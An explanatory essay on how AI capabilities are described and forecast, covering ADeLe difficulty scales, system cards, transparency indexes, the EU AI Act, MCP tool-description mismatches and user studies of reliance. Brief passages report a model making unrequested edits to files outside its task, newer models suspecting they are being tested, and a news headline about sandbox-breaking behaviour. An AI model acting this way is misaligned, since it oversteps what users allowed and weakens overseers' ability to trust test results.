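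Forecasts for a user's own requests could well be worse. The collection mixes school-level questions with olympiad problems, which makes it easy to rank them by difficulty, whereas one person's requests may all be about equally hard. The researchers also left out tasks that need long answers or have several valid ones, such as improving a cover letter. They then removed more than a quarter of the questions collected, mostly because the official answer looked doubtful, the question was ambiguous or subjective, or two automatic graders disagreed.

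The forecasts for o1 are a particular concern because the leading models now reason at length, as o1 does. On unfamiliar benchmarks, ADeLe was barely better than the trained language model at forecasting o1's results. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker forecasts for such models partly to a shortage of very hard questions.

### The 2026 version and newer models

The paper appeared in *Nature* on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). In the original work, GPT-4o was both the rater and the model whose results were easiest to forecast, so its ratings might have reflected what was hard for GPT-4o in particular. In the supplement, the researchers repeated the work with DeepSeek-V3 as the rater. The forecasts were about as good, and GPT-4o was still the most predictable model.

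They also compared the 18 scales with simpler ways of rating questions. In one, GPT-4o rated each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. On familiar tasks, this single rating had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.84 for ADeLe. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the figures were 0.70 and 0.75, so ADeLe's advantage was less than half as large. A user who only wants to know whether to trust an answer could get much of the benefit from the single rating. But it doesn't show why the model is likely to fail, or whether a model with more knowledge would do better.

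Scores from a single benchmark can be cited on both sides of the long argument over whether language models can "reason". A small DeepSeek model, with 14 billion parameters, scored 61.8% on the easy part of OlymMATH, a mathematics benchmark, and 13.3% on the hard part. ADeLe's ratings show that the hard part has more questions at level 4 for logic, calculation and abstraction, while the easy part has more at level 3. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model can reason up to a certain level, and that the hard questions fall around the levels where its success rate drops fastest.

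That seems right, but one curve may not explain the whole drop. With *k* = 1, going up one level lowers the score by at most 24 percentage points, and the model's score fell by 48. Either its curve is much steeper than that, or several demands rose together and their effects added up. The ratings somewhat support the second explanation, because the hard questions also require somewhat more monitoring of one's own thinking and take slightly longer.

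The published profiles cover 15 models. The newest are the December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1 and four small DeepSeek models from January 2025. Microsoft mentions that GPT-5 improves on models that don't reason at length, but its article doesn't include a profile of GPT-5. In a later appeal for others to adopt the method, the ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since the first version. The question ratings can be reused, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues have already used them to forecast other results.

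However, running a current model on the old questions might not be very informative, because even o1 often succeeded at level 5, where the scale stops. Some of the best models' ability scores are above 5, so they come from extending the curve beyond the questions. To do this, the researchers assume that success falls to zero by level 20. They propose a second set of definitions for levels 5 to 10, but someone would also have to find enough questions at those levels. The current scales apply only to text, so they can't be used to profile the cafe robot.

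### How many abilities does a model have?

A profile with 18 scores is worth reading only if a model can be strong on one scale and weak on another. Some research suggests that this happens less often than one might think. Factor analysis uses the scores of many models on many tests to find groups of tests on which the same models do well. Each group suggests an underlying ability, called a factor.

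In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three factors in language models' test scores, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The same year, David Ilić found only one, a general ability. In 2025, Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI found two. If Ilić is right, one number would describe a model almost as well as 18 numbers, and the differences among the 18 in a model's profile would be mostly noise.

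The ADeLe Team replies that these counts depend on which models and tests the researchers chose. Factor analysis can detect an ability only if the models differ in it. If all the models in a sample understand English equally well, comprehension explains none of the differences between their scores, so it doesn't appear as a factor, even though they would all fail without it. An ability that they all lack doesn't appear either. The tests matter too, and Burnham's mostly covered mathematics and reasoning. ADeLe avoids both problems by defining its scales in advance and scoring each model separately, so adding a new model doesn't change the scores of the old ones.

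The team also argues that models are too "jagged" (excellent at some things and poor at others that look easier) to have just one to three abilities. This argument is weaker, because models could all be jagged in the same places. Blandfort and Pawar found something close to that for exam subjects, where almost all the reliable variation was common to the models they tested. One general factor would fit that result well.

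So the reply explains why the studies disagree but doesn't establish that 18 is the right number. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that fewer scales would be enough for forecasting. With only six of the ratings, including a measure of how hard it is to guess the answer, the average AUROC on unfamiliar benchmarks was 0.74, compared with 0.75 for the full set. But the most useful ratings differed between families of models. Spatial reasoning was among the top five for the DeepSeek models but not among the top ten for the Llama models, so someone who dropped it after testing only Llama would have lost useful information about DeepSeek.

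The dispute also matters less for describing the questions than for describing the models. Even if all of a model's abilities rise and fall together, one task can still demand a lot of medical knowledge and another a lot of logic. A user who knows which demand is too high for the model can help it, for example by giving it a medical reference.

### Descriptions in ordinary words

A number such as 4.3 means nothing to someone who doesn't know the scale, so other researchers have had language models turn test results directly into text. *Report Cards* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. Each report card summarizes how a model behaves on one skill or topic. An algorithm writes the summary and revises it in several rounds without human supervision.

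The researchers judge a card by whether it is specific enough to tell one model from another, faithful to what the model can do, and clear and relevant to people. "Sometimes makes mistakes in algebra" is a faithful description of nearly every language model, so it isn't specific enough to help anyone choose between two of them. A card could arguably meet all three standards by clearly describing several real weaknesses, yet leave out the worst one.

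*EvalTree* (2025) describes a method for finding a model's weaknesses within a benchmark. A language model writes a short description of the ability that each question tests. A second program converts the descriptions into lists of numbers, so that similar descriptions have similar numbers. The method then divides the questions into groups, and those into smaller groups, to form a tree. A language model names each branch by summarising the descriptions below it, and the method measures how well the tested model did on each branch.

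Suppose a model gets 80 out of 100 mathematics questions right (these numbers are invented). The tree might have a branch of 20 questions about counting arrangements, of which the model got 8 right (40%), while it got 72 of the other 80 right (90%). The 80% average doesn't show this difference, but the branch does, and its name describes the kind of question the model is weak on.

A low score on a small branch can be due to chance. If a model's true success rate is 70% everywhere, it will still get four or fewer right out of ten about 5% of the time. In a tree with a hundred branches of ten questions each, about five would look like weaknesses, so a user should want to see the result repeated on fresh questions. Also, because the tree groups questions by what they test, a model that fails on long questions in every subject might have no weak branch. ADeLe's scale for how long a task takes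 would detect this.

Both of these methods start from abilities or questions that somebody has already chosen. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) let a language model choose them. One model keeps inventing new tasks for another model, or for itself. Automatic scoring of the answers shows which tasks the tested model can do. The researchers tested models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families and report finding thousands of capabilities, along with surprising failures.

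Lu and colleagues found high agreement between the automatic scores and surveys of people. This is good evidence that the scores are right for the tasks the scientist model set, but much weaker evidence about new tasks, because a model can pass one task of a certain kind and fail the next. The method also finds only what the scientist model's tasks test. A model that examines itself may fail to generate the tasks that would expose its weaknesses, or may mark its own mistakes as correct.

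ADeLe is the better choice for forecasting. It gives a probability for any question that GPT-4o can rate, and the ADeLe paper reports tests of those probabilities on benchmarks that the forecasting program had never seen. A description such as "weak at counting arrangements" is easier to read and clearly applies to a new counting problem. But it doesn't give a failure rate, and it is hard to apply to a problem that involves a little counting and a lot of geometry.

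A developer can combine the two, because the curves already contain the information needed for a readable sentence. With the simplified curve, Llama 3.1 405B's natural-science score of 4.3 becomes "When science is the hardest part of the question, this model answers about four in five questions correctly at high-school level and one in three at graduate level." Unlike the score, this sentence gives a capability, a condition and a probability in words that most users know.

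## What do developers tell users, and what does the law require?

Most developers publish their test results in a document called a model card or system card, rather than giving users a sentence like the one about Llama's science answers. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). Their template has a section on intended use, which covers the tasks and users the developer had in mind and the "out-of-scope" uses that people might wrongly attempt. One sample warning, "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens", gives a condition that users can check before running the model.

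Such a card works best for a model with one task. In November 2026, OpenAI published a card with evaluation details for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, including Mitchell (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, call this a rare move in a field where platforms have relied on a handful of opaque classifiers. A platform that knows how often the classifier is wrong, and on which images, knows most of what it needs. The developer of a general language model can't list all the model's tasks in advance, and its card looks very different.

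### Two system cards from September 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is about 210 pages long. The two are the same model, but Fable is for the general public and has stricter safeguards. The page counts below come from the card's table of contents.

| Subject | Pages |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons | 31 |
| Cybersecurity | 14 |
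| Harmful requests, mental health and bias | 18 |
| Misuse and hijacking of agents | 13 |
| Alignment (whether the model behaves as intended) | 49 |
| The model's own welfare | 27 |
| Capabilities | 40 |

The capabilities chapter is mostly benchmark scores, such as 81.2% on a set of software engineering problems and 62.1% on a test for health professionals. Unless otherwise noted, Anthropic ran the model at maximum effort and averaged five trials. A user with a lower effort setting may get different results.

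Some of the notes on the scores are more useful than the scores. On one programming benchmark, Fable 5.1 did worse at high effort than at medium effort. Anthropic found that at high effort the model sometimes made small, unrequested changes to files outside the task, and that an instruction to be brief reduced the problem. This short capability description gives a condition, an unwanted outcome and a remedy, but a programmer has to read to page 169 to find it.

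Another note concerns a set of scientific computing tasks on which Fable 5.1 averaged 52.6%. Anthropic reports that on two-thirds of these tasks, a given model succeeds either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time, so the average is a poor guide to most of the individual tasks. A scientist would need to know which tasks are in which group.

The chapter on welfare contains some of the best information about everyday failures. Anthropic analysed about 20,000 conversations in its chat app for signs of the model's emotional state. It classified the model's state as negative in 1.5% of them, and task failure was the cause in 90% of those. The most common failures were repeated errors that the user had to correct and flawed documents or other outputs. These failures at least occurred in real use, but the 1.5% is not a failure rate, because a model can fail without showing negative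 emotion.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with seven points about the safety of the launch, beginning with the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI built many of its safety tests from cases that earlier models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic, so users can't read them as the chance of a bad answer. OpenAI also ran these tests without the product's outer safeguards, so the results describe the model, not the service people use. Nineteen days after publication, OpenAI corrected the card's scores on a health benchmark because it had configured the test wrongly.

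Tests for danger occasionally produce a plain statement about ordinary work. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi's review of Anthropic's next system card, quotes the conclusion of an exercise in which teams of experts used the model on biological problems. Anthropic's conclusion, which a biologist can use without knowing anything about benchmarks, was that the model is highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging how new an idea is and which technical details matter.

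Advice on everyday work is easier to find in launch material. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by thezvi, reports that when Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it recommended Opus 5.5 at medium effort for most tasks, Sonnet 5.5 for well-defined everyday work and Haiku 5.5 for simple bulk jobs such as sorting and extracting information. Fable 5.2 was for "ambitious, open-ended technical work", according to TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*. This advice helps users choose between models, but it includes no success rates, and users have to judge whether a job is well defined.

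Users may also get an answer from a different model than the one they chose. When Fable 5.2's safeguards block a request, Opus 4.8 answers if it is about cybersecurity and Opus 5 if it is about biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). So a biologist who picks Fable for its scores may often be using an older model. Anthropic also found that the 5.2 models, more often than any other recent Claude model, expressed suspicion that they were being tested, and acknowledges that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict from tests.

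### What the documents leave out

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. IBM got 95, and xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. The average was 41, down from 58 the year before, although part of the drop may come from new questions and a different set of companies.

Four of the questions are about capabilities. They cover whether a company lists the abilities it trained for, publishes test results at release, provides the code and prompts to repeat the tests, and measures how far the test questions overlap with the training data. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed the overlap, so an outsider can't tell how much of a score comes from memory. Anthropic acknowledges in its card that one mathematics benchmark's June 2026 problems may have been in the training data. None of the four questions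 covers when an ability fails, so a company could get full marks on all of them without stating any conditions of use.

Many smaller developers also leave conditions out of their model cards. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) covers 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. More than 90% of the cards included evaluation metrics, but only about 60% included out-of-scope uses, which are uses the developer advises against.

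Sometimes developers publish the information in a different document. *ES-Trace* (2026) is an audit of 26 code-writing models on ethical sourcing, which covers matters such as emissions. The model cards had no evidence on 55% of the points checked. That fell to 34% when the auditors added technical papers and other documents, so about a third of the points that developers had covered somewhere were missing from the cards. The audit didn't cover abilities, but a user looking for a model's limits could easily have the same trouble.

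Public information is also incomplete for products built on top of models. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for public information on 45 items for each of 30 widely used agents. They found none for 17% of all items and 56% of the safety items. Nearly all the agents ran on models from three families (GPT, Claude and Gemini), but only four agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. A buyer might turn to the model's system card, but it can't cover the tools and permissions that the agent's developer added. The researchers recorded what companies had published and did not test whether it was true.

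Comparing products is even harder because labs choose different tests, or run the same test with different versions, tools or settings, as Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) point out in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*. They and their group turned the documents for 28 models into trading cards with short summaries. According to the GPT-6 Astra card in Free Systems' *Model Cards*, the model completes scientific workflows but leaves a lot of work unfinished in tests of business processes. This summary is much easier to read than a table of scores, but the card also gives the model a capability rating of 99, which may lead readers to overlook the weakness in the summary.

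### Conditions of use for automated vehicles

Makers of automated vehicles state conditions of use much more explicitly. The engineering standards body SAE International calls them the operational design domain, meaning the conditions a driving system is designed for, such as road type, weather, speed and time of day.

Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, for example, drives the car under the conditions it is designed for, and the driver may look away from the road as long as they can take over when asked. In June 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles allowed it on certain highways, in daylight, at up to 40 miles per hour. The permit excluded city and county streets, construction zones, heavy rain, heavy fog and flooded roads.

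These conditions are like the "if" clause in the cafe robot's description, and a driver can check nearly all of them by looking through the windscreen. The manufacturer vouches for Drive Pilot only under these conditions. Unlike the robot's description, the list gives no probabilities, so a buyer who wants to know how often the system makes mistakes under these conditions needs other evidence.

A stated limit may not protect anyone if the system doesn't enforce it. On 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on hit a truck crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, found that the road was outside Autopilot's operational design domain (the conditions it was designed for) because it had cross traffic. Autopilot worked there anyway. The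 board blamed the truck driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention, but it also listed Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot to that domain.

Tesla argued that such limits don't apply to driver assistance because the driver decides where to use it. That would be more persuasive if drivers reliably knew the domain and kept to it. A car can use a map to check whether a highway has cross traffic and, if so, keep the system off. Similarly, the cafe robot could reject orders when its battery is flat. This would be harder for a chatbot's developer because nobody has defined the chatbot's domain.

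### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 13 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires something close to a capability description, but only for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for hiring and credit scoring, and safety components in products such as medical devices. Lawmakers cited the opacity of some AI systems as a reason for the rule, according to the text in Mishcon's *Recital 72*.

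Each high-risk system must come with instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear", in the words of the European Commission's *Article 13*. On capabilities and limitations, the instructions must cover:

- the system's intended purpose;
- the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that users can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them;
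- known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
- where applicable, any features that help to explain the system's output;
- when appropriate, its performance for particular people or groups;
- when appropriate, specifications for the input data and relevant facts about the data used in training and testing;
- where applicable, information that helps users interpret the output.

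The instructions must also include the provider's contact details, any planned changes to the system and its performance, the measures for human oversight, the hardware and maintenance the system needs, its expected lifetime and, where relevant, how to collect and read its logs.

If the cafe robot counted as high-risk, its maker would have to give the 70% success rate and mention the flat battery, which is a known circumstance that affects accuracy. The maker would also have to state where the robot is meant to work, because the Act's definition of "intended purpose", which SpringLex's *Article 13 Transparency and provision of information to deployers* reproduces, includes "the specific context and conditions of use". The duty is less clear if the robot drops wet glasses and the maker never tested any. The article covers "known and foreseeable" circumstances, and the maker could argue that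 nobody foresaw this one, while a regulator could reply that wet glasses are foreseeable in a cafe.

The four adjectives also conflict with each other. "Correct" and "complete" are close to the standards of soundness and completeness, but a complete description of an erratic system can be very long. Bramblett and colleagues had to list particular places and objects to describe theirs, so the description was not very concise.

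Article 13 protects "deployers", the Act's term for people and organisations that use a system professionally. A hospital is a deployer and must follow the instructions it receives. The elderly couple with the household robot are not deployers, so Article 13 gives them no right to instructions, although they may need them more than the hospital does.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

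Most general-purpose language models fall under a different rule, Article 53, which has applied to new models since August 2025. It requires the developer to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. An annex sets out the minimum, which includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and information about the training data. The minimum doesn't include success rates or test scores, so a firm that builds a hiring tool on such a model will probably have to measure the accuracy figures it needs for its own Article 13 instructions. Developers of most open-source models are exempt from this duty to inform companies unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

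### What has been enforced

Article 13 imposes no enforceable duties until December 2027. Article 53 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but the European Commission could not impose fines under it before August 2026, and early compliance was poor. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found in March 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI, among others, had not published one. The paper reviewed five existing summaries, mostly from open-source developers, and gave four of them a passing grade. Since small teams could produce adequate summaries, cost is unlikely to explain the large companies' failure. Developers must also give information to companies that build on their models, but it need not be public, so outsiders can't check compliance with that duty in the same way.

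Ordinary consumer law has had more effect on false claims about abilities. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, a company that advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the commission, independent testing found that the tool was right only 53% of the time on general text, because the company had tuned it for academic writing. The advertisement had left out a condition of use, the kind of text the tool was tuned for. The settlement barred Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence. But consumer law mostly deals with claims companies have made, so it has less effect when a company says nothing about what its system can do.

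### Guidance inside the product

Few users will read a 210-page system card, so what the product itself displays matters more to them. In 2019, Saleema Amershi and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, published 18 guidelines for designers of AI products. The first two are to make clear what the system can do and how well it can do it.

Their examples show how differently designers can treat the two. For the first, they cite an activity tracker that displays everything it measures and explains how, and for the second, a music service that introduces its suggestions with "we think you'll like". That wording signals that a suggestion may be wrong, but not how often. This is probably enough for a listener, who can skip a bad song, but the cafe's staff would need more than a similar hedge, such as "I think I can pick this up".

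Unlike a document, a product can also display a condition when it matters. The robot's order screen could show "battery low: charge before the next pick-up" when the waiter is about to give the order. Experiments still have to test whether people understand and use such statements.

### Descriptions that other software reads

Programs increasingly read capability descriptions. A language model working as an agent chooses among tools, such as a file search or a payment service, by reading a short description of each. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for publishing these descriptions. Under a related standard, Agent2Agent, an agent publishes an "agent card" that lists its skills for other agents. Neither standard guarantees that the descriptions are true.

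Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared 19,200 tool descriptions with the tools' code. They count a description as inconsistent if

$$(\Phi_{\text{claim}}\neq\Phi_{\text{act}})\ \lor\ (\Psi_{\text{act}}\nsubseteq\Psi_{\text{claim}})$$

Here Φ stands for the tool's functions and Ψ for its effects on its surroundings, both as claimed in the description and as they are in the code. The claimed functions have to match the code exactly, but the claimed effects only have to include everything that happens, so a warning about an effect that never occurs doesn't count against the description. The table gives the researchers' examples, all based on a tool that searches files by name.

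| Mismatch | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Overclaimed function | Searches local and cloud files | Searches only local files |
| Undeclared function | Searches local files | Also searches cloud storage |
| Wrong function | Searches local files | Deletes the file |
| Ambiguous function | "Process local files" | Searches local files |
| Undeclared use of resources | Searches local files | First builds an index of the whole disk |
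| Undeclared change | Searches local files | Opens the folder to all users |
| Undeclared data leak | Searches local files | Also sends the search terms to an outside server |

A tool's description is unsound if it claims a function the tool doesn't have, and incomplete if it leaves out a function or effect the tool does have. An unsound description wastes an agent's time or leads it to choose a tool that can't do the job over one that can. An incomplete description can do more harm, because neither the agent nor its user is warned that using the tool may change or disclose something.

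Shi and colleagues found mismatches in 9.93% of the descriptions, and overclaiming was the main problem. If an agent had ten tools and each had an independent 9.93% chance of a mismatch, the chance that at least one description was wrong would be 1 − 0.9007¹⁰, or about 65%. But the mismatches cluster on a small share of servers, so the risk should be lower for an agent with carefully chosen tools and much higher for one connected to a bad server. Some descriptions may be deliberately misleading, but others are out of date because a developer changed the code and forgot to update the description. The most likely explanation for the Replit agent's mistake about rollback is similar.

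Reading 19,200 programs by hand would have been impractical, so the researchers had a language model make the comparison. Models' answers tend to follow the way a question is framed, so the researchers asked once whether the description and code agreed and once whether they disagreed, then had the model resolve any conflict between the two answers. This improved accuracy, but some of the 9.93% will still be the model's errors, and it will have missed other mismatches.

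The comparison also covers only the code, not what happens when the tool runs. If a web search tool's code calls a search service, its description would be consistent in Shi and colleagues' sense, even if it left out the information an agent most needs, such as the service being down half the time.

The opposite problem is a working tool that the agent can't find or use. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) lists 16 issues in which developers had declared or registered a tool incorrectly, for example with a faulty name or wrong parameters. Without a usable description of the tool, the agent may tell its user that the job is impossible.

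Shi and colleagues want tool registries to check each tool's description before accepting it. This seems reasonable, and much easier than checking a description of a language model, because people can find out what a tool does by reading its code but can't do the same with a neural network's weights.

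## Do descriptions help people predict what a system will do?

Someone who has no description of a chatbot has to guess what it can do from the answers they have already seen. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied how people make that guess. They asked people how likely a language model was to get a question right, showed them its answer to a different question, and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 of these before-and-after estimates, on questions from 79 tasks.

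For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the model's answer to one didn't change people's estimate of how it would do on the other. When it did, people often seemed to judge the model as they would judge a person. People who saw Llama-2 70B work out an economic quantity expected it to manage basic arithmetic, as a person presumably could, but it failed. The same model correctly tracked players swapping positions on a soccer team, then got an almost identical puzzle wrong.

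A more capable model can be less reliable in use if people assume that its success on hard problems means it can also solve easier ones. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Someone with 100 questions of each kind soon learns to give the first model only the arithmetic, and all 100 answers are right. The same person sees the second model solve a multivariable problem, assumes it can do all mathematics, and gives it all 300 questions. It gets 200 right, twice as many as the first model, but a third of its answers are wrong.

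Vafa and colleagues score how well people's expectations fit a model with

$$\text{score}=yb+\alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

where *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, *b* is the person's estimate that it will, and α is the weight given to mistakes. Someone with these priorities should use the model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α). In the cafe, where a failed order costs three times what a successful one earns, α is 3 and the threshold is 75%. The table gives average scores, scaled so that 1 is the maximum, for three of the eight models tested.

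| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. This reversal is less dramatic than it sounds. At 99%, nearly the whole score comes from questions the model got wrong. GPT-4's score of 0.379 means that people would have given it roughly a 62% chance on those questions, compared with 61% for Alpaca, a much weaker model. The scaling also removes any credit for making fewer mistakes. The estimates came from BERT, a small language model trained on the survey, not directly from people. More worryingly, the figure was around 60% for all eight models, so people would have expected success on many of the questions where the model failed.

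Users can't rule out errors by giving a model only easy tasks. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models on sums, anagrams, geography, science and practical jobs such as reformatting text. The models did worse on tasks that people expected to be hard, but they also failed on easy ones. No Llama model got 60% of the easiest tasks right, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard tasks. People who checked the models' answers often accepted wrong ones, even on tasks they considered easy. Only simple sums and many of the anagrams, which are easy to check, came close to being safe.

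### Expectations of newer models

Those models are all old now, and none reasoned at length before answering. More recent work suggests that people's sense of difficulty is still useful. *SciPredict* (2026) asked language models to predict the outcomes of scientific experiments. The models did better on predictions that human experts had rated as easier and more feasible, but the models' stated confidence didn't indicate which answers were right. The experts were judging questions in their own field, so ordinary users may be worse at judging difficulty.

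A single success can mislead even when the user repeats the same task. *Beyond accuracy* tested twelve language models on automating medical assessment, running each model three times. Several were flawless whenever they finished but failed completely on at least one run. If a tool works on two runs out of three, two-thirds of the people who try it once will see a perfect result.

### The Zelda user study

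Verma and colleagues tested whether people could use the descriptions that their 2022 method had learned for the Zelda game. They recruited 108 people online and split them into two equal groups. One group read descriptions of the agent's six capabilities, such as defeating Ganon, and the other read what each key on the keyboard does. Everyone then answered the same five questions. For each one, they saw two pictures of the game and had to say which sequence of capabilities or keystrokes would lead from one to the other.

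After discarding careless responses, the researchers had 43 people in the capability group and 41 in the keystroke group. The capability group answered each of the five questions significantly faster. It also gave more correct answers, but the researchers tested only the difference in time for statistical significance.

The descriptions were readable. Before answering the questions, participants matched each capability to one of eight short summaries. In the capability group, everyone matched the same four of the six capabilities correctly, and 91% and 84% of participants matched the other two. The most common mistake was mistaking "pick key" for "break key".

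It is much less clear that the descriptions helped people predict what the agent would do. The two groups chose from different answers, and a keystroke answer could be a string of 13 letters that the reader had to trace across the board. Tracing one takes longer than reading a few phrases like "go next to Ganon", regardless of how well either group understood the agent. A fairer test would have compared the descriptions with another plain-English summary, such as one written by somebody who had watched the agent play.

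The questions also didn't ask whether this particular agent would succeed or fail, and a participant could answer them by working out how anyone might get from one picture to the other. The study is good evidence that, in one small game, people plan more easily with capabilities than with keystrokes. It didn't test the kind of judgement a waiter needs to make about when the robot will drop the glass.

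### Telling people where an AI fails

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) reports an experiment in which 225 people spotted fake hotel reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some saw the answers along with a warning wherever the AI was weak, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". The AI was a mock-up, so the researchers could choose its mistakes in advance. Each person judged 30 items. The AI got 19 of the 20 ordinary ones right, but only two of five in one weak area and one of five in another.

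On reviews and birds, people with the AI and the warnings did significantly better than people working alone. They did not on satellite images, where people working alone were already about 90% accurate. Their overall accuracy was not significantly higher in any of the three tasks than that of people who saw the AI's answers without warnings. With at most 25 people per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

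The warnings helped most with two similar woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these than people working alone, because they accepted its mistakes. The warnings prevented this, since people could tell the birds apart once they knew to check.

On hotel reviews, the warnings didn't improve accuracy on the items they covered. A review is either genuine or fake, so when the AI is right only 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who reversed the AI's answer on the reviews the warnings covered and accepted it on the rest would have got 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 out of 30, or 87%. The participants scored below the 73% they would have got by always agreeing with the AI. The description they were given was accurate, but they apparently didn't know how to use it.

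### Lessons in when to rely on an AI

Training can teach people how to act on a description. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that finds groups of similar cases in which people rely on an AI too much or too little. Each rule combines a language model's plain description of a group, such as clear, uncongested highways at night, with advice to use or ignore the AI there. In each lesson, a participant tries a case, learns whether they and the AI were right, then reads the rule and looks through more cases of the same kind.

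The researchers tested this on two tasks. In one, people judged whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5. The traffic-light experiment had about 50 people in each condition. The table shows average accuracy.

| Condition | Traffic lights | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
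| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons with rules | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, after practice without rules | 80.4% | not tested |
| Person with AI, recommendations but no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Person with AI, lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points, which was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.042). Given the published standard errors, the true gain could plausibly be from 2 to 9 points. The person and the AI were about equally accurate at this task. If their mistakes were independent, at least one of them would be right about 95% of the time, so the lessons achieved only a small part of the gain possible from always choosing whichever one was right.

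The experiment doesn't establish that the rules themselves made the difference. People who practised with feedback but read no rules reached 80.4%, which wasn't significantly better than people who had no lessons. Mozannar and colleagues take this as a sign that the gain came from more than familiarity with the task. But people who read the rules reached 82.6%, and the difference between the two groups could easily be chance.

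The lessons had no effect on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers suggest that the AI was so much better than the participants that they had less to gain from choosing between its answers and their own, and that GPT-3.5's explanations often made it obvious when an answer was uncertain. Showing a recommendation next to each question, without lessons, seems to have lowered accuracy by about five points, though the drop wasn't significant after correction, and people took six seconds longer per question.

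Everyone in these experiments, including those without lessons, saw a card with the AI's average accuracy and its accuracy in several categories, so the experiments tested what the lessons added to a description. But the card for the traffic-light task wasn't very usable. It gave the AI's accuracy as 62% for images with one to four traffic lights and 86% for images with none, and a participant who could count the traffic lights to see which figure applied wouldn't have needed the AI.

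### Wording and length

Most users get no lessons or card. They see only the system's answer, and its wording can change how much they believe it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the chance that the answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o. People's estimates separated right answers from wrong ones little better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.6. The models' internal probabilities for their answers reached 0.75 to 0.78, so the explanations left out information that the models had.

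The researchers then varied the explanations, opening them with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Each opening came in a long version, a short version and a version without reasons. With GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one 34. The researchers assigned these styles regardless of whether the answer was right. People's confidence closely followed the wording. It also rose with length, although longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

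People's readiness to follow the wording would help them if the wording were accurate. To estimate how much, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation from existing data, and nobody used a system that adjusted its wording to its confidence.

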